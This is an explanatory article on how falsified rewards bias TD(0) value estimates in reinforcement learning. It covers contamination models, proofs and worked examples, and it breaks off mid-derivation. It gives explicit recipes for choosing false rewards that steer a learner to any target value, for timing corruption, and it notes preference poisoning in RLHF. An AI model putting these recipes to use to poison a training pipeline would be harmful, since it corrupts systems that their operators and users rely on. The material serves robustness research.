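# How false rewards bias TD(0) value estimates in reinforcement learning

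## TD(0), value estimates and models of reward corruption

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards. Temporal-difference methods, a family of methods within it, estimate how much reward will follow a given situation. Richard Sutton introduced them in 1988, and a few years later Gerald Tesauro used one to build TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that played at the level of human experts. TD(0) is the simplest of these methods. After each step, it adds the reward just observed to its discounted estimate for the new situation, then moves its estimate for the previous situation a little way toward that sum.

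Rewards are TD(0)'s only source of information about how much a state is worth, so an adversary who can falsify them can bias the value estimates. If the false rewards can be arbitrarily large, falsifying even a small fraction of the rewards is enough to shift the estimates by any amount. How this happens depends on what TD(0) computes from true rewards and what the adversary is allowed to do.

### States, rewards and values

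The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At every time step the environment is in one of a finite number of states. The learner takes an action and receives a reward (a single number), and the environment moves to the next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state.

TD(0) performs policy evaluation, which means it evaluates a fixed policy without trying to improve it. With the policy fixed, the problem can be described without actions, as a chain of states with a reward at each. The entry in row s and column s′ of the transition matrix P is the probability that s′ follows s. R(s) is the average reward in state s, and individual rewards may vary around it. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Maity and Mitra, 2025), the first analysis of TD learning with linear features under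 adversarial reward corruption, requires only that the average and variance of the rewards be finite.

Rewards that come later count for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times its face value. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third. The value of a state is the expected discounted sum of everything that follows from it:

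V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … , starting from s ]

The first reward in this sum belongs to the current state, and the rest is γ times the value of the next state. So the values satisfy the Bellman equation, V = R + γPV.

Most of what follows uses an example with two states. The next state is always state 1 or state 2 with probability 0.5 each, regardless of the current or earlier states. State 1 gives a reward of 1, state 2 gives a reward of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A reward of 1 at every step would have a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. On average, half the steps give a reward of 1, so the average value of the two states is 5. State 1 gives a reward of 1 immediately, and the next state has an expected value of 5, so V(1) = 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. State 2 gives no immediate reward but has the same expected future, so V(2) = 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

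### The TD(0) update

With two states and known probabilities, we can solve the Bellman equation by hand. TD(0) is for cases where P and R are unknown and there may be too many states to store a separate value for each.

The learner uses linear features to handle a large number of states. Each state s is described by a short vector φ(s) of K numbers. For a delivery robot, these might be the battery level and the distance to the depot. The learner keeps a vector θ of K weights, one for each feature, and estimates the state's value as the weighted sum φ(s)ᵀθ. Stacking the feature vectors of all states as rows gives a matrix Φ, so Φθ is the list of all estimates. A lookup table is a special case with one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 in all others. The weights are then the value estimates themselves. The two-state example uses this form.

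Suppose the process was in state s, paid a reward r, and moved to state s′. TD(0) changes the weights as follows:

θ ← θ + α [ r + γφ(s′)ᵀθ − φ(s)ᵀθ ] φ(s)

The first two terms in the bracket, the reward and the discounted estimate for the next state, add up to the target. Subtracting the third term, the current estimate for s, gives the temporal-difference error. The step size α, a small positive number, determines how much of this error the learner corrects in one update. The factor φ(s) spreads the correction over the weights in proportion to the features of s, so one observation also changes the estimates for other states that share those features. In a lookup table, it changes only the estimate for s.

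In the two-state example, suppose the current estimates for states 1 and 2 are 4 and 3, and α = 0.1. The process starts in state 1, gives a reward of 1 and moves to state 2. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 and the error is 3.7 − 4 = −0.3, so the estimate for state 1 falls from 4 to 3.97, further from the true value of 5.5. If the process had stayed in state 1, the target would have been 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, the error +0.6, and the new estimate 4.06. The two cases are equally likely, so the estimate rises by 0.015 on average, and this average step determines where the estimates end up.

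The TD(0) target contains an estimate, which may be wrong. Learning from one's own estimates is called bootstrapping, and it makes the theory harder than the formula suggests. *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (Bhandari, Russo and Singal, 2018) points out that the update does not follow the gradient of any fixed error measure, although it resembles gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce an error. The target changes whenever the weights do, so proving that TD(0) converges requires a separate argument.

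### The limit with true rewards

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, gave that argument for linear features. They use costs instead of rewards, but the mathematics is the same. For a finite number of states, their conditions are mild. The chain must be able to get from any state to any other, and it must not return to its states in a fixed cycle. No feature may be a linear combination of the others. The step sizes must shrink over time, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The standard choice is 1/t at step t. The infinite sum lets the weights move as far as they need to, and the finite sum of squares lets the noise die out. Under these conditions, the weights converge with probability 1, from any starting point, to a single vector θ*, the clean limit.

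To find θ*, one averages the update over everything that can happen. In the long run the chain spends a fixed share π(s) of its time in each state. These shares make up the stationary distribution, and D is the matrix with the shares on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the two-state example both shares are one half. Weighting each state by its share, and each next state by its probability, turns the average update (before multiplication by α) into a linear expression, Āθ + b̄, where

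Ā = ΦᵀD(γP − I)Φ  and  b̄ = ΦᵀDR

and I is the identity matrix. The learner stops drifting where the average update is zero, and that gives the clean limit:

θ* = −Ā⁻¹b̄

The rewards appear only in b̄. Ā contains the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the share of time the chain spends in each state. These shares also appear in b̄.

For the two-state example with a lookup table, Ā has −0.275 on the diagonal and 0.225 off it, and b̄ is (0.5, 0). The matrix −Ā⁻¹ has 11 on the diagonal and 9 off it, so θ* = −Ā⁻¹b̄ = (11 × 0.5, 9 × 0.5) = (5.5, 4.5), which exactly matches the true values. At θ*, the temporal-difference error from either state is +0.45 or −0.45, depending on the next state, and averages to zero.

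Why the weights should actually go to θ* and stay there is a matter of distances. Measure the distance between two lists of values by their root-mean-square difference, weighting each state by its share in D. Now take any list of values V and look one step ahead, replacing it by R + γPV. If one does this to two different lists, the distance between the results is at most γ times what it was before. The new list may be one that the features cannot express, so project it: replace it by the nearest list that they can. Projection never increases a distance. The two operations together therefore pull all lists toward each other, and there is exactly one list that they leave unchanged. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that this list is Φθ*. With Π for the projection, it satisfies the projected Bellman equation:

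Φθ* = Π(R + γPΦθ*)

Bhandari and colleagues give a lower bound on how strongly the average update pulls the weights toward θ*. The update always has a positive component in the direction of θ*. That component, multiplied by the distance from the current weights to θ*, is at least (1 − γ) times the squared distance between the current value estimates and those at θ*. The guaranteed pull is therefore weak when γ is close to 1.

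If some choice of weights reproduces the true values, TD(0) converges to it. If none does, an error remains even when all rewards are true. That error is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error the features allow, a factor of about 2.3 at γ = 0.9. Suppose the two-state learner had a single feature, equal to 1 in both states. Then Ā = −0.1 and b̄ = 0.5, so θ* = 5, and the learner would assign the value 5 to both states. Each estimate would be off by 0.5, the smallest error possible when both states share one value. Because this error occurs without false rewards, their effect is best measured from the clean limit θ*. Below, "bias" means the difference between the limit with partly false rewards and the limit with true ones.

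The guarantee also requires that states be sampled as the chain itself produces them. In a shorter companion paper, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy report that for any other sampling frequencies one can construct a chain and a set of features on which TD(0) diverges. An adversary who changes only the rewards of a fixed policy does not violate this condition, because the chain still visits the same states in the same proportions.

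### Four ways to limit an adversary

Reward poisoning is the deliberate falsification of the rewards a learner observes during training, which changes what it learns. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, describe an attacker who sits between the environment and the learner and changes each reward r into r + δ before it arrives. They contrast this with test-time attacks, which distort what a trained policy observes, for instance by altering a few pixels of a video game, without changing the policy itself. In policy evaluation, the learner still sees the true states and transitions, and only the rewards may be false.

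An adversary who could change every reward by any amount could fabricate any data they wanted, leaving little to analyse. So every study limits either how many rewards are false or how far the false rewards can be from the true ones.

The oldest way to limit the number of false rewards comes from a model that the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964 for ordinary data sets. In the version that Maity and Mitra use for TD(0), the learner receives a true reward with probability 1 − ε at each step, independently of all earlier steps. With probability ε, it receives a reward from a distribution that the adversary controls, which may vary by state and over time and may contain numbers of any size. The corruption fraction ε is below one half. If ε = 0.01 and the two-state chain runs for 10,000 steps, about 100 rewards will be false, around 50 of them in each state. In the simplest case, the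 adversary picks one fixed false reward C(s) for each state and reports it whenever a reward in that state is corrupted. This is the case with an exact formula for the corrupted limit.

Under Huber contamination, chance selects which rewards are corrupted, and the adversary chooses only their replacements. Under strong contamination, the adversary also chooses which rewards to corrupt. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) defines strong contamination for a fixed data set, where the adversary inspects all the data and then replaces any fraction ε of the points with arbitrary values. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) adapts the definition to learning over time by requiring that, at every moment, at most a fraction ε of the rounds so far are corrupt. Q-learning is a relative of TD(0) that estimates the value of actions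 and so learns which to take. In the paper's setting, each round delivers a reward for every pair of state and action, and a corrupt round may falsify them all. With ε = 0.01, this adversary cannot corrupt any of the first 99 rounds, whereas a Huber adversary may corrupt the first.

An adversary's freedom to choose which rewards to falsify matters more than the exact number it falsifies. Kamath explains that a Huber adversary can only add bad data, while a strong adversary can also remove good data. Suppose one state in a chain gives a large reward and is visited once in 2,000 steps. With ε = 0.001, a strong adversary can erase almost all of those rewards, while a Huber adversary can falsify only about one in a thousand of them.

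Some adversaries fall in between. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) describes an "oblivious" adversary, who must decide which fraction of the data to corrupt, and how, before seeing any of it. Huber's adversary is weaker still, because the corrupted points must also be independent of one another. A proof that an adversary can do some harm is therefore a stronger result if it holds for a Huber adversary, while a proof that a defence works is stronger if it holds against a strong adversary.

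Neither of these models restricts the size of a false reward. Zhang and colleagues cap it by requiring that δ never exceed some Δ in either direction, but they don't limit how often the attacker strikes. With Δ = 0.5, the reported reward in state 1 of the example could lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 at every visit. The application itself often imposes such a cap. A click can only be recorded or not, a star rating runs from one to five, and a reading outside the possible range would expose the attacker. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, limit both the largest change at any one step and the number of steps with a change, on the grounds that a realistic attack has to stay hidden.

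The last kind of limit caps the total corruption, which is the sum of the absolute sizes of all reward changes over training. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an attack can succeed when this total grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. The timing of the changes also matters. In an experiment in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a greedy attack that changed the reward at every step reached its limit early, after which the learner received true rewards and the attack did poorly. TD(0) converges to θ* from any starting weights, so once an attacker has used up a fixed total, enough true rewards will correct the estimates. A fixed total can therefore distort the estimates only in a training run of limited length. To change the weights TD(0) converges to,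 the attacker must keep adding false rewards in proportion to the true ones, as a corruption fraction allows.

A model of reward corruption can also limit both the number and the size of false rewards. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses Huber contamination, in which each reward is corrupted with a fixed probability, and adds a soft limit on the size of the false rewards by penalizing the attacker for exceeding it. For TD(0), Huber contamination with a cap on the size of false rewards is the combination that gives a finite, calculable bias.

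### What the adversary knows, and how false rewards could get in

Maity and Mitra assume the adversary has complete knowledge of the decision process, including the transition probabilities and the true rewards. Zhang and colleagues' attacker also knows the learning algorithm and observes the learner's table of estimates as it changes. Only future randomness is hidden from it. Zhang and colleagues call an attack adaptive if the falsification depends on the learner's current estimates, and non-adaptive if it depends only on the state, the action and the next state. A fixed false reward for each state is a non-adaptive attack.

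These assumptions are pessimistic, which suits a defence because a guarantee against an all-knowing adversary also covers an ignorant one. They are less convincing as a description of real attackers. Xu and colleagues instead assume an attacker who knows neither the algorithm nor the environment, and who sees each state, action and reward as it occurs but has no significant memory for storing them. How much knowledge an attack on TD(0) needs depends on its aim. Steering the estimates to one chosen set of values requires knowing Ā, and therefore the transition probabilities, the visiting shares and the features. Inflating all the estimates requires no knowledge. The crudest attack that Xu and colleagues consider adds a fixed amount to the reward at random moments, regardless of state and action. They dismiss it as an inefficient way to make an agent act badly, but it would raise every value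 estimate in the two-state example.

Maity and Mitra have in mind power grids and teams of robots, where a learner might receive false rewards because a sensor has failed or somebody has hijacked it. A sensor that fails at random fits Huber's model closely and involves no malice. Kamath also counts errors in compiling the data among the causes of contamination. A hijacked sensor is closer to the strong model, because the hijacker can read the true value before deciding whether to replace it.

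Fake users can also corrupt rewards. Recommendation systems often use clicks, purchases or viewing time as rewards, and a conversational system may use a user's apparent mood, so a hostile user can make it record a low reward by answering a friendly greeting with anger. Zhang and colleagues cite the chatbot Tay, which a group of Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks shortly after its release. Tay is a real example of hostile users, but not a documented case of falsified numerical rewards.

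People who rate a system's output can do similar harm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots, people compare two answers and mark the better one. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study an attacker who flips some of these marks in a finished data set. A flipped mark only partly resembles a false reward in TD(0), because a mark is a choice between two options and influences the learned behaviour indirectly.

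Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give the example of training on a simulator from an untrusted source, in which somebody has tampered with the reward channel. Of all these routes, this is the one where an attacker with complete knowledge is most plausible, since whoever wrote the simulator also wrote its transition probabilities and rewards.

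## Theory: where TD(0) converges when some rewards are false

TD(0) still converges when an adversary replaces a fixed fraction of the rewards, but the weights settle at a different point. Maity and Mitra derived a formula for that point and proved that the adversary can put it anywhere with any nonzero fraction.

### A fixed false reward for each state

Maity and Mitra keep the conditions on the chain, the features and the step sizes under which TD(0) converges with true rewards. They take the simplest case of Huber contamination, with one fixed false reward C(s) for each state. The adversary can set each C(s) to any finite number, however large. They also assume that true rewards have no noise, so a true reward in state s is always R(s).

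Neither simplification favours the adversary. Maity and Mitra leave out the noise only to isolate the effect of the corruption. The limit depends only on the average rewards, which noise with a finite variance would not change. The adversary also never varies the false rewards, although the Huber model would allow it.

Fixed false rewards allow TD(0) to converge. Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, studied attackers who falsify every reward, and they call an attack "stealthy" if it always falsifies the same transition in the same way. Their proof that the learner converges relies on this consistency. An adversary who varies the falsification can prevent convergence. For example, if the step size is 1/t and every false reward at step t equals t², each false reward moves a lookup-table estimate by roughly t, so the estimates never converge if false rewards keep arriving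 forever.

### The corrupted limit

To find where the weights go, split the TD(0) update into a part that contains the weights and a part that does not:

θ ← θ + α [ A_t θ + b_t ]

where A_t = γφ(s_t)φ(s_{t+1})ᵀ − φ(s_t)φ(s_t)ᵀ and b_t = φ(s_t)r_t

The reward r_t appears only in b_t. A_t depends on the features of the current and next states and on the discount factor, none of which the adversary can change, so its long-run average is still Ā.

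The long-run average of b_t does change. In state s the learner now observes R(s) with probability 1 − ε and C(s) with probability ε, so the average observed reward is

R̃(s) = (1 − ε)R(s) + εC(s)

Putting R̃ in place of R in the formula for b̄ gives the new average, b̃ = ΦᵀDR̃.

It remains to show that TD(0) converges to the point where the new average update, Āθ + b̃, is zero. In their main proof, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy assume that each transition has one fixed cost. In their conclusions they add that the proof extends to noisy costs, provided that the distribution of the noise depends only on the current state and that its moments are not too large. Randomly falsified rewards meet both requirements, because the adversary's replacements depend only on the state and each observed reward takes one of two finite values. The weights therefore converge with probability 1 to

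θ̃* = −Ā⁻¹ΦᵀDR̃ = (1 − ε)θ* + ε(−Ā⁻¹ΦᵀDC)

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's proof also explains why these false rewards cannot make the weights diverge. The pull toward the limit comes from Ā alone, so the adversary changes the limit without weakening the pull.

The learner's data are exactly what it would see in a process whose true rewards were random with mean R̃. TD(0) correctly evaluates that process instead of the intended one.

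The formula is a weighted average of the clean limit θ*, with weight 1 − ε, and the parameters TD(0) would learn if every reward were false, with weight ε. Even at ε = 0.01, where the false rewards have only 1% of the weight, their contribution can be large because it is also proportional to C, which has no upper limit.

### Reaching any chosen target

Suppose the adversary wants the learner to end up with some particular weights w. Maity and Mitra give a list of false rewards that achieves this:

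C_w = (1/ε) D⁻¹Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Ā [ (1 − ε)θ* − w ]

We can check it by multiplying by ΦᵀD, as the formula for the corrupted limit requires. D cancels D⁻¹ and ΦᵀΦ cancels its inverse, which leaves (1/ε)Ā[(1 − ε)θ* − w]. Multiplying this by −εĀ⁻¹ gives w − (1 − ε)θ*, and adding the clean part, (1 − ε)θ*, gives w. D⁻¹ and (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ both exist under the theorem's conditions. The chain spends a positive share of its time in every state, so D has no zeros on its diagonal. No feature is redundant, so ΦᵀΦ is invertible.

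The formula for C_w is correct but gives little idea of what the adversary is doing. The Bellman equation leads to a simpler choice. Rearranged, it gives the rewards that belong to any list of values: R = (I − γP)V. So Φw would be the true values of a process with the same transitions and with rewards (I − γP)Φw. The adversary only has to make the average observed rewards match that list, and solving (1 − ε)R + εC = (I − γP)Φw for C gives

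C = (1/ε) [ (I − γP)Φw − (1 − ε)R ]

With this choice, b̃ = ΦᵀD(I − γP)Φw. That is −Āw, by the definition of Ā, so the limit is −Ā⁻¹(−Āw) = w.

The two formulas can give different false rewards for the same target. TD(0) uses C only through ΦᵀDC, which is a list of K numbers, one per feature. C has one entry per state, and there are usually far more states than features. Adding any list z with ΦᵀDz = 0 to C therefore does not change the limit. With a lookup table, there are as many features as states, so the only such z is zero and both formulas give the same answer.

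The learner with a single feature equal to 1 in both states has a clean limit of 5. Suppose an adversary wants to lower its estimate to 0 with ε = 0.01. The formula for C_w gives a false reward of −49.5 in both states, while the Bellman-based formula gives −99 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. Both make the observed rewards average zero across the two states, and this learner's estimate depends only on that average. The adversary can therefore choose the first option to halve the size of the largest false reward, or the second to avoid changing any rewards in state 2, where the true reward is already 0.

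Features also limit which value functions an adversary can make TD converge to. Maity and Mitra write in their abstract that the adversary can make TD converge to any value function, which is true with a lookup table. With fewer features than states, the adversary can still produce any weights, but those weights can represent only some value functions. The single-feature learner gives both states the same value whatever its rewards, so no adversary can make it rank state 2 above state 1.

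Q-learning has the same vulnerability. Maity and Mitra proved in an earlier paper that corrupting a small fraction of rewards can cause arbitrarily large errors, and *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) covers the case where states are corrupted as well.

### Only the mean shift matters

Subtracting the clean limit from the corrupted one gives the bias:

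θ̃* − θ* = −Ā⁻¹ΦᵀD · ε(C − R)

The term ε(C − R) is the mean shift, the amount by which the adversary changes the average observed reward in each state. The corruption fraction and the false rewards affect the limit only through this product. An adversary that corrupts a tenth as many rewards can therefore move the limit by the same amount if it makes each change ten times as large.

For a target w, the Bellman-based choice produces a mean shift of (I − γP)Φw − R, which does not depend on ε. The adversary can therefore compute the shift first and then set each false reward to the true reward plus the shift divided by ε.

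In the two-state example, the true values are 5.5 and 4.5. Suppose the adversary wants a lookup-table learner to swap them, assigning 4.5 to state 1 and 5.5 to state 2. The average value is still 5, so the discounted expected value of the next state is still 4.5 from either state. The average observed rewards must therefore be 4.5 − 4.5 = 0 in state 1 and 5.5 − 4.5 = 1 in state 2. The true rewards are 1 and 0, so the mean shift is −1 in state 1 and +1 in state 2. At ε = 0.01, each false reward must differ from the true reward by 100 times the mean shift, which gives false rewards of 1 − 100 = −99 in state 1 and 0 + 100 = 100 in state 2.

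The weighted average gives the same result. If every reward were false, the learner would converge to −94.5 for state 1 and 104.5 for state 2. Weighting the true values by 0.99 and these values by 0.01 gives 0.99 × 5.5 − 0.945 = 4.5 for state 1 and 0.99 × 4.5 + 1.045 = 5.5 for state 2.

The estimates stay at these wrong values because the errors from true and false rewards cancel on average. When the estimate for state 1 is 4.5, the true reward of 1 produces an average temporal-difference error of +1, which pushes the estimate up toward its true value on 99 visits out of 100. On the remaining visit, the false reward of −99 produces an average error of −99. The average error over all visits is therefore 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0.

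The same swap at other corruption fractions looks like this:

| Fraction of rewards corrupted (ε) | False reward in state 1 | False reward in state 2 | Expected corrupted rewards in 10,000 steps | Variance of the observed reward in each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −9 | 10 | 1,000 | 9 |
| 0.01 | −99 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| 0.001 | −999 | 1,000 | 10 | 999 |

Every row has the same mean shift, limit and expected total corruption. Each false reward differs from the true one by 1/ε, and about 10,000 × ε of them arrive in 10,000 steps, so the absolute changes add up to about 10,000. A lower corruption fraction gives the adversary fewer rewards to change but does not reduce the total change needed. Limiting the size of each false reward would protect the learner, because a small ε would then also mean a small mean shift.

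The top row, where every reward is false, lies outside the Huber model as Maity and Mitra use it, because they require ε to be below one half. Huang and Zhu analysed this setting and proved that TD(λ), which includes TD(0) as the case λ = 0, converges under consistent falsification to the solution of the usual equation with the false costs in place of the true ones. The mean-shift identity connects their result to rare corruption, because changing every reward in a state by 1 leads TD(0) to the same estimates as changing one in a hundred by 100.

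### How a false reward in one state affects the others

An adversary can change a state's value estimate by falsifying rewards only in other states. Suppose that in the two-state example the adversary falsifies rewards only in state 2, reporting 100 with probability 0.01. The average observed reward there rises from 0 to 1, the same as in state 1, so both value estimates converge to 10. The limit for state 1 rises from 5.5 to 10 even though every reward observed in that state is true.

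With a lookup table, the bias in the value estimates is (I − γP)⁻¹ times the mean shift. The entry of this matrix in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by a process that starts in s. In the example, the entry for visits to state 2 is 4.5 starting from state 1 and 5.5 starting from state 2, where the starting visit counts as 1. These entries equal the increases in the value estimates, from 5.5 to 10 for state 1 and from 4.5 to 10 for state 2. An adversary who can falsify rewards in only one state therefore does the most damage per unit of mean shift in a state that the process visits soon and often.

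Shared features spread the bias further. Huang and Zhu simulated a walk along a row of 20 states that steps left or right with equal probability, with a discount factor of 0.9. The learner had only three weights, so its estimates had to follow a quadratic curve. The attacker changed only the last state's cost, from 1 to 20, but the estimates at other states also moved far from their correct values. They moved partly because of discounted visits to the last state and partly because bending the curve at one end changes its height elsewhere. A Huber adversary with ε = 0.01 could produce the same limit under TD(0) with a false cost of 1,901 in the last state.

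### The limit and the time it takes to get there

The theorem gives the limit of the weights after infinitely many steps, but not how long the adversary needs to bring them close to it. An adversary who corrupts a tiny fraction of rewards can choose the limit but has little control over a short run. In the table's ε = 0.001 row, each state receives only about five false rewards in 10,000 steps. A state might receive two in one run and nine in another, and because each one is huge, the estimates after 10,000 steps could land well above or below the target. At ε = 0.1, each state receives about 500, and the outcome is much more predictable.

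The choice of target also affects how fast the bias builds up. In the two-state example, the difference between the two estimates converges ten times as fast as their average. With a constant step size of 0.1, the expected update closes about 5% of the remaining gap in the difference per step and 0.5% of the remaining gap in the average. Swapping the two values changes only their difference, so the bias from a swap builds up much faster than the bias from raising both values to 10. The learner also learns the average slowly from true rewards.

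Exact convergence depends on shrinking step sizes, but many programs use a constant step size so that they can keep adapting. Maity and Mitra point out that the weights then keep fluctuating around the biased limit θ̃*, in a region whose size grows with the false rewards.

### What the adversary has to know

The Bellman-based formula for hitting an exact target requires less information than the formula for C_w. Both use the transition probabilities, the true mean rewards, the discount factor, the features and the corruption fraction, but the formula for C_w also uses the visiting shares in D.

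An adversary with a slightly wrong model of the chain can still steer the learner close to its targets. Suppose the adversary in the swap example believes that the chain stays in its current state with probability 0.6 rather than the true 0.5. The Bellman-based formula then gives false rewards of −90 and 91 instead of −99 and 100. The learner converges to 4.59 and 5.41, each 0.09 from its target, and still ranks the two states the wrong way round. Because the limit is linear in the false rewards, small mistakes in C cause proportionally small misses, although the constant of proportionality can be large when γ is close to 1.

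An adversary can cause a large error even without looking at the state, by reporting a reward of 1,000 on 1% of steps. This raises the average observed reward by about 10 in every state. With γ = 0.9, it adds about 100 to every value in a lookup table, so the two-state learner's estimates converge to roughly 105.4 and 104.5. Maity and Mitra simulate a constant bias of this kind on a 100-state process, and it leaves TD(0) with a large error.

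However, a constant false reward can barely change the learned weight. Suppose the learner has a single feature that equals +1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2. The chain spends half its time in each state, so a constant false reward pushes the weight up in state 1 exactly as much as it pushes it down in state 2. With true rewards, the weight converges to 0.5. With 1% of the rewards replaced by 1,000, it converges to 0.495, and this small change comes from the missing true rewards.

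An adversary who can see the current state can easily get around this, still without knowing the transition probabilities, the features or the true rewards. They can draw a random number for each state once, multiply all of them by a very large constant, and report the results as rewards from then on. If the numbers come from a continuous distribution, the probability that the false rewards cancel for a given set of features is zero. The adversary cannot predict the learned values, but can make the error as large as they want by raising the multiplier.

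An attacker who starts out ignorant can still do targeted damage. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents an attack called U2 for an adversary with no prior knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithms. U2 tries to make a sequence of agents learn a harmful policy, rather than a particular set of values, and it provably performs almost as well as the best attack with full knowledge. For TD(0), an adversary who observes states and true rewards for long enough could similarly estimate P and R, but would still need the learner's features and discount factor to target values exactly.

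## Theory: why the TD(0) update has no protection

An adversary can make TD(0) converge to any value estimate because the update does not bound the effect of a single reward. The step size influences how long that effect lasts but not the bias.

### One false reward

If an adversary raises a reward in state s by δ, the update moves the weights by an extra αδφ(s). Doubling δ doubles the extra step, however large δ already is.

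In the two-state example, suppose that the estimates are 4 and 3, that α = 0.1, and that the process moves from state 1 to state 2. The true reward of 1 lowers the estimate for state 1 from 4 to 3.97. The false reward of −99 from the swap attack gives a target of −99 + 2.7 = −96.3 and an error of −100.3, so the estimate falls to −6.03, even though no state can have a value below 0 when the true rewards are all 0 or 1. A person reading the list of rewards would notice −99 at once, but TD(0) has nothing to compare it with, because it stores only the current weights and perhaps a step counter, with no record of earlier rewards or their usual range.

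Bootstrapping then spreads the error to state 2. If the process returns from state 2 to state 1, the target for state 2 is 9 lower than it would have been, so the estimate for state 2 drops by an extra 0.9. True rewards correct these errors slowly. After 100 further steps, both estimates are on average still about 3 lower than they would have been, although every reward in state 2 was true.

Capping or discarding large rewards would make a learner underestimate states whose true rewards are rare but large. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1,000 on one visit in 1,000 and 0 otherwise. Its mean reward is 1, but a learner that discarded all rewards above 100 would estimate it as 0. TD(0) evaluates such a state correctly when all rewards are true because it gives large rewards their full weight, but it also gives full weight to large false rewards.

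### TD(0) as a sample mean

The simplest possible process has one state, which follows itself at every step. If the mean reward is 1 and γ = 0.9, its value is 1/(1 − γ) = 10. With a lookup table, the update is

V ← V + α[r + γV − V] = (1 − α(1 − γ))V + αr

Number the steps from 0 and let the step size at step t be 1/((1 − γ)(t + 1)). This schedule meets the conditions for convergence, and Bhandari and colleagues use a version of it for one of their error bounds. The update becomes

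V_{t+1} = [ tV_t + r_t/(1 − γ) ] / (t + 1)

which is the usual way to update a running average when a new number arrives. The first update erases the starting estimate, and after T steps

V_T = (r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}) / (T(1 − γ))

With these step sizes, the TD(0) estimate is the sample mean of the rewards divided by 1 − γ. Suppose that in a run of 10,000 steps one reward is a false 100,000 and the others average 1. Wherever the false reward occurs in the run, the sample mean is about 11 instead of 1, and the estimate is about 110 instead of 10.

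Statisticians measure this weakness with the breakdown point, the largest fraction of a data set that an adversary can replace with arbitrary values while the estimate stays within a finite range. Davies and Gather (2005) trace the idea to work by Frank Hampel in 1968 and 1971. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, shows that the sample mean has a breakdown point of 0, because one bad value can move it arbitrarily far. The median's breakdown point is just under one half in a large sample. In the one-state process, TD(0) also has a breakdown point of 0. An adversary can raise the estimate to about 1,010 instead of 110 with a single false reward by making that reward a million instead of 100,000.

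The lecture notes also prove that an estimator can tolerate corruption of at most half the data if adding a constant to every observation changes the estimate by that constant. An adversary who can replace half of the data can substitute a copy of the genuine half shifted by a million. The same dataset could have arisen if the shifted half were genuine and the other half had been replaced, so no estimator can be close to the truth in both cases.

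More states and better features do not raise TD(0)'s breakdown point. After any number of steps, the weights equal a term from the starting weights plus a weighted sum of all the rewards so far. Each reward's coefficient in that sum depends on the visited states and the step sizes, not on the reward's size. The most recent reward, for example, has the coefficient αφ(s). If φ(s) is nonzero, an adversary who falsifies that one reward can move the weights any distance along φ(s).

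Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, warns that the breakdown point is a very rough notion that ignores how the data are distributed. The breakdown point also gives little information about the error in long runs. If the one-state process runs for a million steps instead of 10,000, the false reward of 100,000 raises the estimate by only 1.

The influence function describes the effect of a small, steady fraction of false rewards. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) defines it as the rate at which an estimate changes when a tiny fraction of the data moves to a single point x. In the one-state process with mean reward R, replacing a fraction ε of the rewards with x changes the limit of the value estimate to [(1 − ε)R + εx]/(1 − γ). The influence function is therefore (x − R)/(1 − γ), which grows without bound as x grows. The median has a bounded influence function, as *Detection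 and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (2022) notes when comparing it with the mean.

### How long a false reward lasts

With a constant step size, timing matters. Every later update multiplies the old estimate in the one-state process by 1 − α(1 − γ), so after j further steps each unit of false reward still contributes

α(1 − α(1 − γ))^j

to the estimate. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.1 × 0.99^j. A false reward of 100,000 raises the estimate by about 10,000 at first. The effect halves every 69 steps, and after 1,000 steps it is down to about 0.4. An adversary with only one false reward to spend should therefore use it just before training ends.

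Adding up the contributions over all later steps gives α/(α(1 − γ)) = 1/(1 − γ), which doesn't depend on the step size α. A larger step size makes the initial effect of a false reward larger but also makes it fade faster, so the total stays the same.

When false rewards keep arriving, the step size does not change the bias, as long as it is constant and small enough for the effect of each false reward to fade. At any moment, the estimate contains the remaining effects of all earlier false rewards. If each reward is false with probability ε, and a false reward exceeds the true one by δ, the mean reward rises by εδ and these effects add up on average to εδ/(1 − γ).

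### Rare, large false rewards make the estimate swing

For a mean shift of Δ, each false reward must differ from the true one by Δ/ε. If the true rewards do not vary, the observed reward then has variance

ε(1 − ε)(Δ/ε)² = Δ²(1 − ε)/ε

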